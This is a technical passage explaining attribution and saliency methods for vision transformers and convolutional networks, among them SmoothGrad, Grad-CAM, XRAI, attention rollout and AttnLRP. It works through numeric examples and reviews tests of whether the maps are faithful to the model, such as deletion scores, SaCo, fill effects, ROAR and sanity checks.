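A score can also ripple slightly as the image changes, and the gradient then reflects the ripple more than the trend. Take a score of x + 0.002 sin(1000x), where x is the brightness of one pixel between 0 and 1. The ripple never moves the score by more than 0.002, but the gradient, 1 + 2 cos(1000x), swings between −1 and 3. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient, and averages over n repetitions:

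M = (1/n) Σₖ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂x

Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the example, 50 repetitions with σ = 0.01 give about 1 ± 0.2. With σ = 0.0005, the noise is much narrower than the ripple, so 88% of the ripple would remain no matter how many repetitions were used.

The noise level therefore changes the map, much as a threshold changes a mask. In *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023) chose the level that performed best in tests on 200 images. Heavy noise also produces images unlike the training data, so the average may describe how the network treats noisy images rather than the original. SmoothGrad does not solve saturation either. In the capped steering network, the noise would have to push the sum from 8 to below 4 before any gradient appeared.

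VarGrad, a variant, maps the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. It would assign about 2 to the rippling pixel and 0 to a pixel whose slope is always 1.

### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Gradients at the level of pixels often depend little on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients for "cat" traced the edges of both animals. Grad-CAM stops at a late layer instead, where the features have more to do with whole objects. In a convolutional network, that layer has many channels, and each channel k has a value Aᵢᵏ at every location i. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all Z locations to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative results to zero:

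aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂F/∂Aᵢᵏ

mapᵢ = max(0, Σₖ aₖAᵢᵏ)

In many convolutional networks, the classifier averages each channel over the image before using it. The gradient of a channel is then the same at every location, so averaging the gradient loses no information. The map is coarse, however, because a grid of perhaps 7 by 7 covers the whole image.

In a vision transformer, one can arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each of their 768 numbers as a channel. This fails at the end of the network because the classifier uses only the class token there, so the gradient for every patch token is zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the normalized tokens that enter the last block, where the patches can still affect the class token through attention.

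At that point a patch's gradient contains its attention weight, and averaging over locations discards that weight. Suppose two patches both have a value of 5 in a channel that signals "dog", and the class token's attention weights for them are 0.5 and 0.01. With the attention weights held fixed, the patches add 2.5 and 0.05 to the class token's evidence for "dog". Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the same average and makes the patches equally bright. If a channel raises the score at some locations and lowers it at others, the average may be close to zero.

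Nishankar and colleagues also report misplaced peaks in EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that omits softmax and needs less computation. They attribute this to the model's final features, which were spread more evenly over the image than those of Swin, a hierarchical transformer. The explanation is plausible, but they compared the spread on only 20 images.

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) applies Grad-CAM to the attention maps of the last layer's heads instead of to the tokens' features. Both adaptations are called Grad-CAM, so two papers that report results for "Grad-CAM on a transformer" may have tested different maps.

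Brocki and colleagues keep each patch's own gradient instead of averaging. Their class-discriminative attention map gives patch i the value

Sᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Tᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the normalized token that enters the last attention layer. The formula doesn't mention attention weights, but they enter through the gradient, as in the one-layer model. A negative value marks evidence against the class.

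The score F can be computed without a classifier. Brocki and colleagues also average the final class tokens of, for example, ten dog pictures and use the similarity to that average as the score. This provides a score for DINO, which has no classes of its own. They also adapt SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients by altering these tokens instead of the image. Completeness then holds for the tokens, but not necessarily for individual pixels.

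Brocki and colleagues state that their maps explain only the classifier and the last block of the transformer. The same applies to Grad-CAM on patch tokens. If a background token has stored information about an aircraft elsewhere in the picture, either method may highlight empty sky because it correctly identifies that token as important.

### Growing regions from image segments

Thresholding a gradient map usually gives scattered pixels. XRAI, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, divides the image into segments before using the attributions. It runs a standard segmentation program, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, six times with settings from fine to coarse. The resulting segments overlap, and their total area is about six times that of the image. XRAI drops segments of fewer than 20 pixels. It widens the rest by 5 pixels because attributions on the two sides of an edge often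 belong together.

XRAI then computes Integrated Gradients with the black and white baselines. Starting from an empty mask, it repeatedly adds the segment whose new pixels have the highest average attribution, until the mask covers the image. It ranks the regions by the order in which it adds them. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the mask contained one bird when it covered 3% of the image and both when it covered 10%.

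The table shows an invented example with a balloon. Half of the pixels along the cloud's edge have an attribution of 0.12 each, and the other half have −0.112 each.

| Segment | Pixels | Total attribution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 400 | 8 | 0.020 |
| Balloon with basket | 500 | 9 | 0.018 |
| Meadow | 2,000 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Cloud edge | 50 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

A threshold on single pixels would first select the 25 positive pixels at the cloud's edge, because each has six times the balloon's average attribution. XRAI selects the balloon first, because the positive and negative values at the cloud's edge nearly cancel. The basket comes next, adding 100 new pixels with a total attribution of 1, an average of 0.01. Ranking by total attribution would put the meadow first.

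Kapishnikov and colleagues based this on the observation that attributions summed over a region were more reliable than those of single pixels. For the class "cat", the attributions had a positive sum inside the cat's box and a negative sum inside the dog's box, although both boxes contained pixels with positive and negative attributions.

Their published results come from a variant that averages over the whole enlarged mask instead of only the new pixels. In the example, that variant would add the cloud edge before the basket (0.0182 compared with 0.0180), because the cloud edge is small and barely lowers the average. They note that averaging over only the new pixels can work better.

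XRAI can include a dark or saturated pixel that Integrated Gradients missed, as long as its segment scores well. But XRAI takes its outlines from the photograph, not the classifier, as does the colour program that Simonyan and colleagues used, so it can also include pixels that the classifier didn't use. The fine segments reduce this risk but don't remove it. Cutting the map itself, as Kim and Canny did with attention, bases the borders on the model's weights but produces ragged or arbitrary shapes.

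### Blobs in the gradients of a vessel model

Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025), in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, cut gradient maps into regions directly, after filtering them for shape. They studied U-Nets, a common type of convolutional network for medical images, which marked blood vessels in three-dimensional scans of the liver and brain. Such a network makes a separate decision for every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, so they selected points where vessels branch or end, and points halfway along a vessel. For each selected point that the network had correctly marked as vessel, they mapped the signed gradient of the output at that point.

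A Frangi filter then measured how the map curves in three directions around each voxel, at scales from 2 to 16 voxels. Otsu's method, which automatically finds the threshold that best separates values into two groups, turned the result into a mask. The table shows what remained after small pieces were removed.

| | Liver scans | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps | 2,612 | 8,529 |
| Maps with a blob of positive gradient near the point | 99.7% | 94.6% |
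| Average gradient size inside blobs, relative to outside | 109 times | 356 times |
| Median distance from the blob's centre to the point | 0.64 voxels | 0.20 voxels |

The Frangi filter responds more strongly to some shapes than others, but this probably didn't create the blobs. Doctors normally use the filter to enhance vessels, and with the formula and settings that Garret and colleagues give, one of its factors cuts the response to a perfectly round spot to 14% of the response to a tube. But the filter blurs the map first, which makes any compact peak look rounder.

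The properties of the gradient maps correlated little with a vessel's thickness, its tubular shape or the number of vessels connected to it. Garret and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use little of the wider anatomy. The evidence for strong local sensitivity is good, but the conclusion that the models use little context is less secure. The ratios compare averages per voxel, and there are many more voxels outside the blobs. If a blob covers one voxel in a thousand, a ratio of 109 still leaves 90% of the total gradient outside it, and a ratio of 356 leaves 74%. Much of that may be noise, but some could be weak influence from distant vessels. Saturation could also hide context that the network uses, since the analysis included only points that the network had marked correctly. Hiding the surrounding vessels would test the use of context more directly.

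### Attention across layers

The other way to improve on raw attention is to trace it through all the layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced rollout for text models. Each layer adds an attention-weighted mixture of the tokens to the tokens it received. If V contains the old tokens and A the attention weights averaged over heads, the new tokens are V + AV, or (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Halving A + I makes each row sum to one again. Rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last:

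Rₗ = ½ (Aₗ + I) Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

Some papers leave out the ½. This only doubles every number in each layer and doesn't change the picture.

The table gives invented attention weights for a transformer with two layers and three tokens. Each row shows where the token on the left gets its information. In the second layer, only the class token's row matters, because the classifier uses only that token's output.

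| Layer and receiving token | From class token | From dog patch | From cat patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, class token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1, dog patch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, cat patch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, class token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

After the first layer, the rollout rows are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for the class token, (0, 0.75, 0.25) for the dog patch and (0, 0, 1) for the cat patch. In the second layer, adding the identity and halving turns the class token's row into (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Multiplying it by the first-layer rows gives:

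dog patch: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.25

cat patch: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.39

The remaining 0.36 belongs to the class token. In the last layer's raw attention, the dog patch gets 0.5 and the cat patch 0.3. Rollout reverses the order because, in the first layer, the class token already attended strongly to the cat patch and the dog token also received information from it.

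Rollout gives the same numbers for "dog" as for "cat" because it uses only attention weights, which the model computes before the classifier produces any score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that rollout can't separate contributions for a class from contributions against it, so amounts that should cancel may add up.

Rollout also gives the residual connection and the attention step equal weight in every layer, whatever their actual sizes, and ignores the value vectors. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution because of their simplifying assumptions. In their small six-layer text model, rollout's last-layer ranking correlated at 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention.

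They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could pass from each input to the class token. It agreed slightly better with gradients from the same model, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which is about 1.5 billion for the 197 tokens of a typical vision transformer.

Recent papers interpret rollout more narrowly. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it because it stays close to the routing in the forward pass, but acknowledges that it doesn't distinguish between classes.

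### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method makes the trace class-specific by multiplying every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The layers then combine much as in rollout. R starts as the identity, and each layer updates R to R + ĀR.

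Computing gradients requires the tokens' contents, which rollout ignored. Suppose the dog patch starts with one unit of dog evidence, the cat patch with one unit of cat evidence and the class token with none. Each layer only adds the attention-weighted mixture of tokens to each token. Each class's score is the amount of evidence for it in the final class token, which is 0.99 for "dog" and 1.57 for "cat".

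For the dog score, the gradient of a second-layer attention weight is the amount of dog evidence in the attended token after the first layer: 0.2 for the class token, 1.5 for the dog token and 0 for the cat token. Multiplying these gradients by the attention weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 0.04, 0.75 and 0. In the first layer, only attention to the dog patch can affect the dog score. Weight times gradient is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 for the class token's attention to that patch and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the dog token's. Combining the layers gives 1.04 × 0.24 + 0.75 × 1.25 = 1.19 for the dog patch and 0 for the cat patch. The same steps for the cat score produce a different map.

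| Map | Dog patch | Cat patch |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Rollout, for either class | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Gradient-weighted, for "dog" | 1.19 | 0 |
| Gradient-weighted, for "cat" | 0.25 | 1.65 |
| True contribution to the dog score | 0.99 | 0 |
| True contribution to the cat score | 0 | 1.57 |

In this simplified network, rollout correctly measures how much of each patch reaches the class token, since the true contributions are exactly four times its unrounded values. However, it doesn't show which score the information affects. The gradient-weighted maps do, but they wrongly assign the dog patch 0.25 for "cat", although the patch contained no cat evidence. Its token copied that evidence from the cat patch in the first layer, and the identity matrix in the formula still treats the token as belonging to the dog patch.

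Removing negative products also hides evidence against a class. If the classifier subtracted cat evidence from the dog score, the product for the cat token in the second layer would be −0.6, and the method would set it to zero. The cat patch would then look irrelevant to "dog" even though it lowers the score. However, removing negative products before averaging across heads keeps heads with opposite effects from cancelling each other out.

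The more complicated 2020 version of Chefer and colleagues' method multiplies the gradient by a relevance value for each attention weight, which it obtains by passing the class score backward through the network. The 2021 version multiplies the gradient by the attention weights themselves and also covers models in which text attends to images. *GMAR* (2025) makes a smaller change to rollout. It uses gradients to weight whole heads, so it can't raise one patch and lower another within the same head.

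### Passing relevance back with AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the technique behind the 2020 version, treats the class score as a fixed amount of relevance. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs according to how much each contributed. Attention complicates this because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image.

AttnLRP, developed by Achtibat and colleagues, has specific rules for these steps. As Nishankar and colleagues describe it, half of the relevance of each product goes to the attention weights and half to the values. The weights' half then passes back through softmax by way of a linear approximation, and the method splits it again between queries and keys. With the derivative of softmax written out, the softmax rule assigns to the score zⱼ behind attention weight αⱼ a relevance of

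zⱼ (rⱼ − αⱼ Σₖ rₖ)

where rⱼ is the relevance of the weight itself. If a patch has 30% of the attention and 30% of the relevance, its score gets nothing. It gets something only when the two shares differ.

Relevance therefore reaches the patches through the values as well as the attention weights, and the method never multiplies attention tables across layers. This addresses rollout's main omission, although the equal split between weights and values is a convention, not something measured in the model. The method also needs a suitable rule for every operation. Nishankar and colleagues report that the published software has no attention-specific rules for the windowed, hybrid and linear-attention designs they tested, so they ran it only on the original vision transformer.

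### Decision-aware propagation

*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, April 2026) adds Grad-CAM to rollout. The method computes a Grad-CAM value for each patch and rescales the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The class token's value is always 1. In every layer, the method multiplies the entry of A + I that links receiving token i to source token j by both tokens' values, dᵢdⱼ, then rescales each row to sum to 1. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary rollout.

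Gradients control which patches can pass on information, whereas GMAR uses them only to weight heads. Jo and colleagues point out that dᵢ multiplies every entry in row i, so it cancels when they rescale the rows, and only the value of the source patch has an effect.

Under the formula, a patch with a Grad-CAM value of zero also gets zero in the final map, because every path from it is blocked in the first layer. At least one patch always has this value, and usually more do, because Grad-CAM sets negative results to zero. If Grad-CAM misses part of an object, attention can't restore it, so the method inherits the problems of Grad-CAM on patch tokens.

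Jo and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which multiplies a finished rollout map by the Grad-CAM values once. To compare the versions, they kept the top 10% of patches, blacked out the rest, and measured what share of the model's original confidence remained. For the Base-size transformer, the share was 27.3% with rollout alone, 57.0% with Grad-CAM alone, 62.9% with the single multiplication and 63.3% with the full method. By this measure, combining the two sources helps, but applying Grad-CAM in every layer adds almost nothing. The full method gave more compact maps, with 36% of the total value in the top tenth of the patches compared with 28%. Its intermediate maps also agreed much better with its final map, but this agreement only measures the method's consistency with itself and doesn't show that either map is faithful to the model.

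## Tests of whether a map reflects what the model used

A test of faithfulness has to compare a map with the model's behaviour. Most tests hide parts of the image in an order taken from the map and record how the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores to evaluate maps without human judgment. To compute a deletion score, one ranks the patches (or pixels) by their map values, removes them in steps from the highest down, and records the model's confidence in the original class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share removed. If the map ranks the important patches first, confidence falls early and the area is small.

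| Patches removed | Confidence with map A | Confidence with map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The area of each step is its width times the average confidence at its two ends. The total area is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075) = 0.29 for map A and 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.175) = 0.54 for map B, so map B is worse.

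Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds patches from most to least important, so a larger area under the score curve is better. With the same fill, removing patches from least to most important produces exactly the same images. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) uses this removal method. It sets the 196 patches of each image to zero one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and subtracts one area from the other. A random map has an expected difference of zero, a reference point that a single deletion score lacks.

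Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for the insertion and deletion scores. For insertion, they added pixels to a blurred canvas, because a classifier might mistake an oval piece of image on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The fill affects the scores enough that using blur can reverse a ranking of methods.

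*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion rewards maps with a few sharp peaks, while insertion rewards more spread-out maps, which add secondary evidence early. It recommends deletion because the images in the first steps stay close to real ones. That reason is sensible, but the method proposed in the paper also does best on deletion.

A low deletion score doesn't always mean that a map highlights the object. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues tested eleven methods on a Base-size vision transformer. When removed pixels were replaced with black, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.06, and the worst insertion score, 0.16. In a photograph of a bird, the pixels removed using its map were scattered over the whole image. The model's confidence collapsed, but a person could still see the bird. Scattered black pixels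 damage every patch they touch, so a map can score well just because its deletions disrupt the model efficiently.

### Faithfulness correlation

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the patches, so two maps that rank the patches identically get the same result, even if one gives the top patch 40% of the importance and the other gives it 97%. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposed a measure that also uses the values. It hides many random sets of patches, one set at a time, and computes the correlation between the sum of each set's values on the map and the resulting drop in the model's score.

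Suppose four patches contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to a score that is the sum of their contributions. A map with these values has a correlation of 1 over the six possible pairs of patches. A map with the values 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 has the same deletion score but a correlation of only 0.74. The correlation is therefore lower for maps that rank patches correctly but exaggerate or flatten the differences between them. However, the measure relies on the effects of patches adding up, which they don't when cues are redundant.

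Bhatt and colleagues used faithfulness, low complexity and low sensitivity as criteria for explanations. An explanation has low sensitivity if it changes little when the input barely changes. Their main result was a way to combine several explanations into one with lower complexity or sensitivity.

### SaCo and random maps

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, objected to cumulative removal. By the time a deletion test removes the sky from a picture of an elephant, it has already removed the elephant, so it never measures the sky's effect by itself. Their Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) sorts the pixels from highest to lowest map value and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value and records the drop in the model's confidence.

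SaCo then compares every pair of groups. The difference between their totals on the map counts as positive if the group with the higher total also causes at least as large a drop, and as negative otherwise. The score is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it lies between −1 and 1. For example, suppose three groups have totals of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and cause drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the highest total and causes the largest drop, so its pairs with the other two add 0.3 and 0.5. The second group has a higher total than the third but causes a smaller drop, so that pair subtracts 0.2. The score is (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.6.

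Wu and colleagues applied SaCo and four cumulative measures to ten methods, using three vision transformers and three sets of images. They also included a map of random numbers. It scored close to zero on SaCo, as it should. On the other measures, the random map did about as well as some established methods, including Partial LRP and Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, and sometimes beat them. In one photograph, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by the 2020 method, raw attention or random numbers.

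Part of this may come from how they built the random map. They describe drawing a separate number for every pixel, so removing the top 30% puts holes in every patch of the image. As with the bird, this damages a picture more than removing whole patches. A fairer random map would use one number per patch. Even so, the result shows that a low deletion score means little unless the same test includes a random order.

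SaCo also shows which changes to an attention map helped. The table gives the average score on ImageNet.

| Map | Last layer only | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights with their gradients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Adding gradients roughly doubled the score, and combining the layers gave a smaller gain. But gradients alone scored slightly below raw attention, with Integrated Gradients at 0.16 and Grad-CAM at 0.11.

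These scores depend on K, the number of groups. With five groups instead of ten, raw attention's score rises from 0.18 to 0.32 and matches that of ATTCAT, another attention-based method, which scored twice as high as raw attention with ten. SaCo also ignores the size of the drops, so a pair misordered by a thousandth counts as much as one misordered by a half. It hides groups one at a time, so it can miss cues that substitute for each other.

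On single images, SaCo's rankings correlated only weakly with those of the other measures (0.18 to 0.22), which correlated with each other at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that the older measures overlook something important. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) suggests a more neutral reading, in which such measures differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, how they assess the model's response, and how they combine the results. SaCo differs from deletion in all three respects, so their disagreement alone doesn't show which is better.

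### The effect of the fill

All of these tests rely on altered images that the model rarely or never saw in training. The main objection to tests that hide parts of an image is that when confidence falls after someone blacks out a patch, the cause may be the missing content or the black square itself.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much the fill matters. They removed 16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and examined the predictions of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When half of each image was blacked out at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. With only a quarter of the image missing, the network's wrong predictions were already largely unrelated to the photographs. Filling the squares with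 the average colour or with random colours had much the same effect.

The fill used for removed squares also undermined the evaluation of maps. Jain and colleagues removed the squares that LIME ranked highest and counted how often a ResNet changed its answer. They did this with explanations of the ResNet itself, of an identical network trained from another random start, and of a vision transformer, as well as with random explanations. All four changed the answers at about the same rate, so the test could not be used to distinguish real explanations from random ones. The black squares affected the answers more than the loss of what they covered. The fill also made LIME's own maps unreliable. When Jain and colleagues produced them with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked squares agreed little more than random choices would.

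Blur is a gentler fill, and it reduced the bias in the ResNet without eliminating it. However, Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognize the class of photographs they had completely blurred, so a model may keep using content that the test treats as removed.

### Dropping tokens

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill to replace hidden patches, because its attention layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the hidden patches' tokens after the model had added position vectors but before the first attention layer, so the remaining tokens kept their positions. With this change, a small vision transformer often kept its original answer after losing large parts of the image, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the original.

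In the LIME test, the transformer's own explanations now changed its answers fastest, followed by explanations from the same model trained from a different starting point. The ResNet's explanations and random explanations had little effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes the same contrast with ResNet-50 and also recommends dropping tokens.

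Some of the improvement comes from the architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer as well, it showed much less bias than the ResNet. Dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

Dropping tokens works only on whole patches, so a region that doesn't follow patch boundaries has to be expanded to cover every patch it touches. It also can't partly hide a patch, which some methods need to do to optimize a mask. It doesn't work on convolutional networks, and Englebert and colleagues, who use the same technique to produce maps, note that it doesn't directly apply to hierarchical transformers such as Swin.

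Dropping a token also redistributes attention among the remaining tokens, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. In the earlier example, the wall, the grass and the dog had attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the dog score was 0.56. If one drops the wall and the other tokens' pre-softmax scores stay the same, the grass's weight rises to 0.75 and the dog's to 0.25, so the dog score rises to 1.25. The wall had contributed 0.06 to the dog score, yet removing it more than doubles that score. A test that drops tokens therefore measures the wall's contribution together with a second real effect, which is that the wall took attention away from the dog.

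### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels in every image in the dataset with a fill, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has seen the fill throughout training, a loss of accuracy should come from the lost information rather than from the model's unfamiliarity with the fill. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each method and each share of pixels removed, to average out chance.

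On artificial data, ROAR behaved as intended. When a bad ranking caused uninformative inputs to be removed first, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that on real images, several established methods did little better than random rankings. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on small photographs, retrained models were still as accurate as the original after 70% of the pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients.

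Integrated Gradients may still have been right about the original model despite that result, because the retrained model can learn to use whatever remains, including cues that the original ignored. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore argues that ROAR reveals more about which features in the data are informative than about the model under study. Redundant inputs make this worse. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

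*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can also use the positions of the removed pixels. If a map always highlights the outline of a dog, the holes trace that outline, and the new model can learn to recognize it. Accuracy then stays high because the map was good. Blurry maps leave less detailed holes, which may be one reason they do well. In the test on small photographs, smoothing one of the better maps improved its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a later procedure that fills the holes with more realistic values.

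Training a new model for each test also takes a lot of computing time. Jain and colleagues took about 20 hours to train a ResNet-50 on four graphics processors. Comparing four methods at five levels of removal, with five repeats, would take 100 such runs, or about 83 days on the same machine.

A compromise that needs less computation is to retrain once with random patches missing. Jain and colleagues did this with half the patches removed, and the LIME test could then distinguish real from random explanations for the ResNet. But the explanations apply to the retrained network, so they don't help a company check a model already in use. For the transformer with dropped tokens, retraining hardly changed the results, which suggests that the ordinary model already handles missing tokens well.

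### Four fills on breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, from September 2026, compares fills on a more recent transformer. The researchers trained a classifier to label breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The classifier processes each three-dimensional scan as a series of slices using DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, then combines the results in another transformer. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

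The study computed maps with seven methods and removed patches in steps of 5%. It replaced each removed patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, or hid it from the model with attention masking, which blocks a token inside the attention layers and so resembles dropping it. The black and white values were far outside the range of the real scans. The table gives deletion scores for four of the methods, where lower is better. Grad-SAM weights attention maps by their gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients over locations.

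| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Best method's lead over random | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

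With black patches, the best method barely beats a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods do far better than random. The scores with black patches are all close to one third. Since the researchers averaged the results over three classes, this is about what one would expect if the model predicted the same class for every scan almost from the first step.

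The researchers conclude that fixed-value fills make methods look similar to random masking. This holds for black and partly for white, but when the fill is the darkest value in the scan, the methods' lead over random masking is nearly as large as with attention masking. The problem seems to be more that the fill is far outside the normal range than that it is a fixed value.

The paper also states that the ranking depends strongly on the fill. The top two methods do change places, but their scores differ by 0.01 or less, well within the 95% confidence intervals. There is much stronger evidence that the fill affects how far scores are from random. The paper is also inconsistent about the rollout variant GMAR, which scores 0.412 with attention masking in one table and about 0.445 in another. This doesn't affect the two leading methods.

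Rollout and last-layer attention produce the same map for every class, whereas gradient methods can produce a map specific to the class whose confidence the test measures. To compare them on equal terms, the researchers averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes in the second part of the study. The table gives deletion scores with attention masking.

| Method | Map for one class | Same map for all classes |
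|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 |

When averaged over the classes, gradient-weighted rollout is no better than plain attention, and Grad-CAM falls most of the way to the random score of 0.512. So much of the advantage of these two methods seems to come from being given the class. But the averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which means they count evidence against a class the same as evidence for it. This could also have lowered Grad-CAM's score, and the study doesn't separate its effect from that of averaging.

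The choice of score mattered less. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.637, versus 0.505 for a random order), while gradient-weighted rollout scored slightly better when only the first 30% of removals counted. In a scan with a malignant lesion, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed considerably.

The classifier was right only 57% of the time. The researchers correctly reply that a map should be faithful to a weak model too, but the ranking of methods may differ for a stronger model. They tested one task and one architecture.

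### Randomizing the model

A map can look convincing because it follows the edges in the image, regardless of what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking for this by replacing the model's learned parameters with random ones, recomputing the map for the same unmasked image, and comparing it with the original. They randomized either a single layer or successive layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input.

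One test is to change the model's weights and see whether the map changes. For example, the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient map (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. A method whose map stays the same when the weights change can't explain what the model learned. A second test is to train a model on shuffled labels, which should also change the map.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the checks showed that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are largely independent of the model's parameters. Both methods had done well on other measures. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produces maps with crisp outlines.

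In this check, randomizing only the final classifier makes the model's answers meaningless but doesn't change the rollout or raw attention maps, because neither depends on the class score. A gradient map would change, because it is computed from the class score.

However, passing the check is only weak evidence that a map reflects what the model used. In the example with the wall, the grass and the dog, random queries and keys would change the raw attention map, so the map would pass even though it ranks the dog last.

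The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put several objects in each picture and trained one model to recognize, for instance, the digit and another to recognize the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random model. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, the maps of a trained and a random model may both highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. A method may therefore fail the original check partly because of the test images.

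### Changing objects in the scene

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the conclusions that people draw from saliency maps of agents that learn to play video games by trial and error. In 11 papers on such agents, they found 46 claims based on these maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence.

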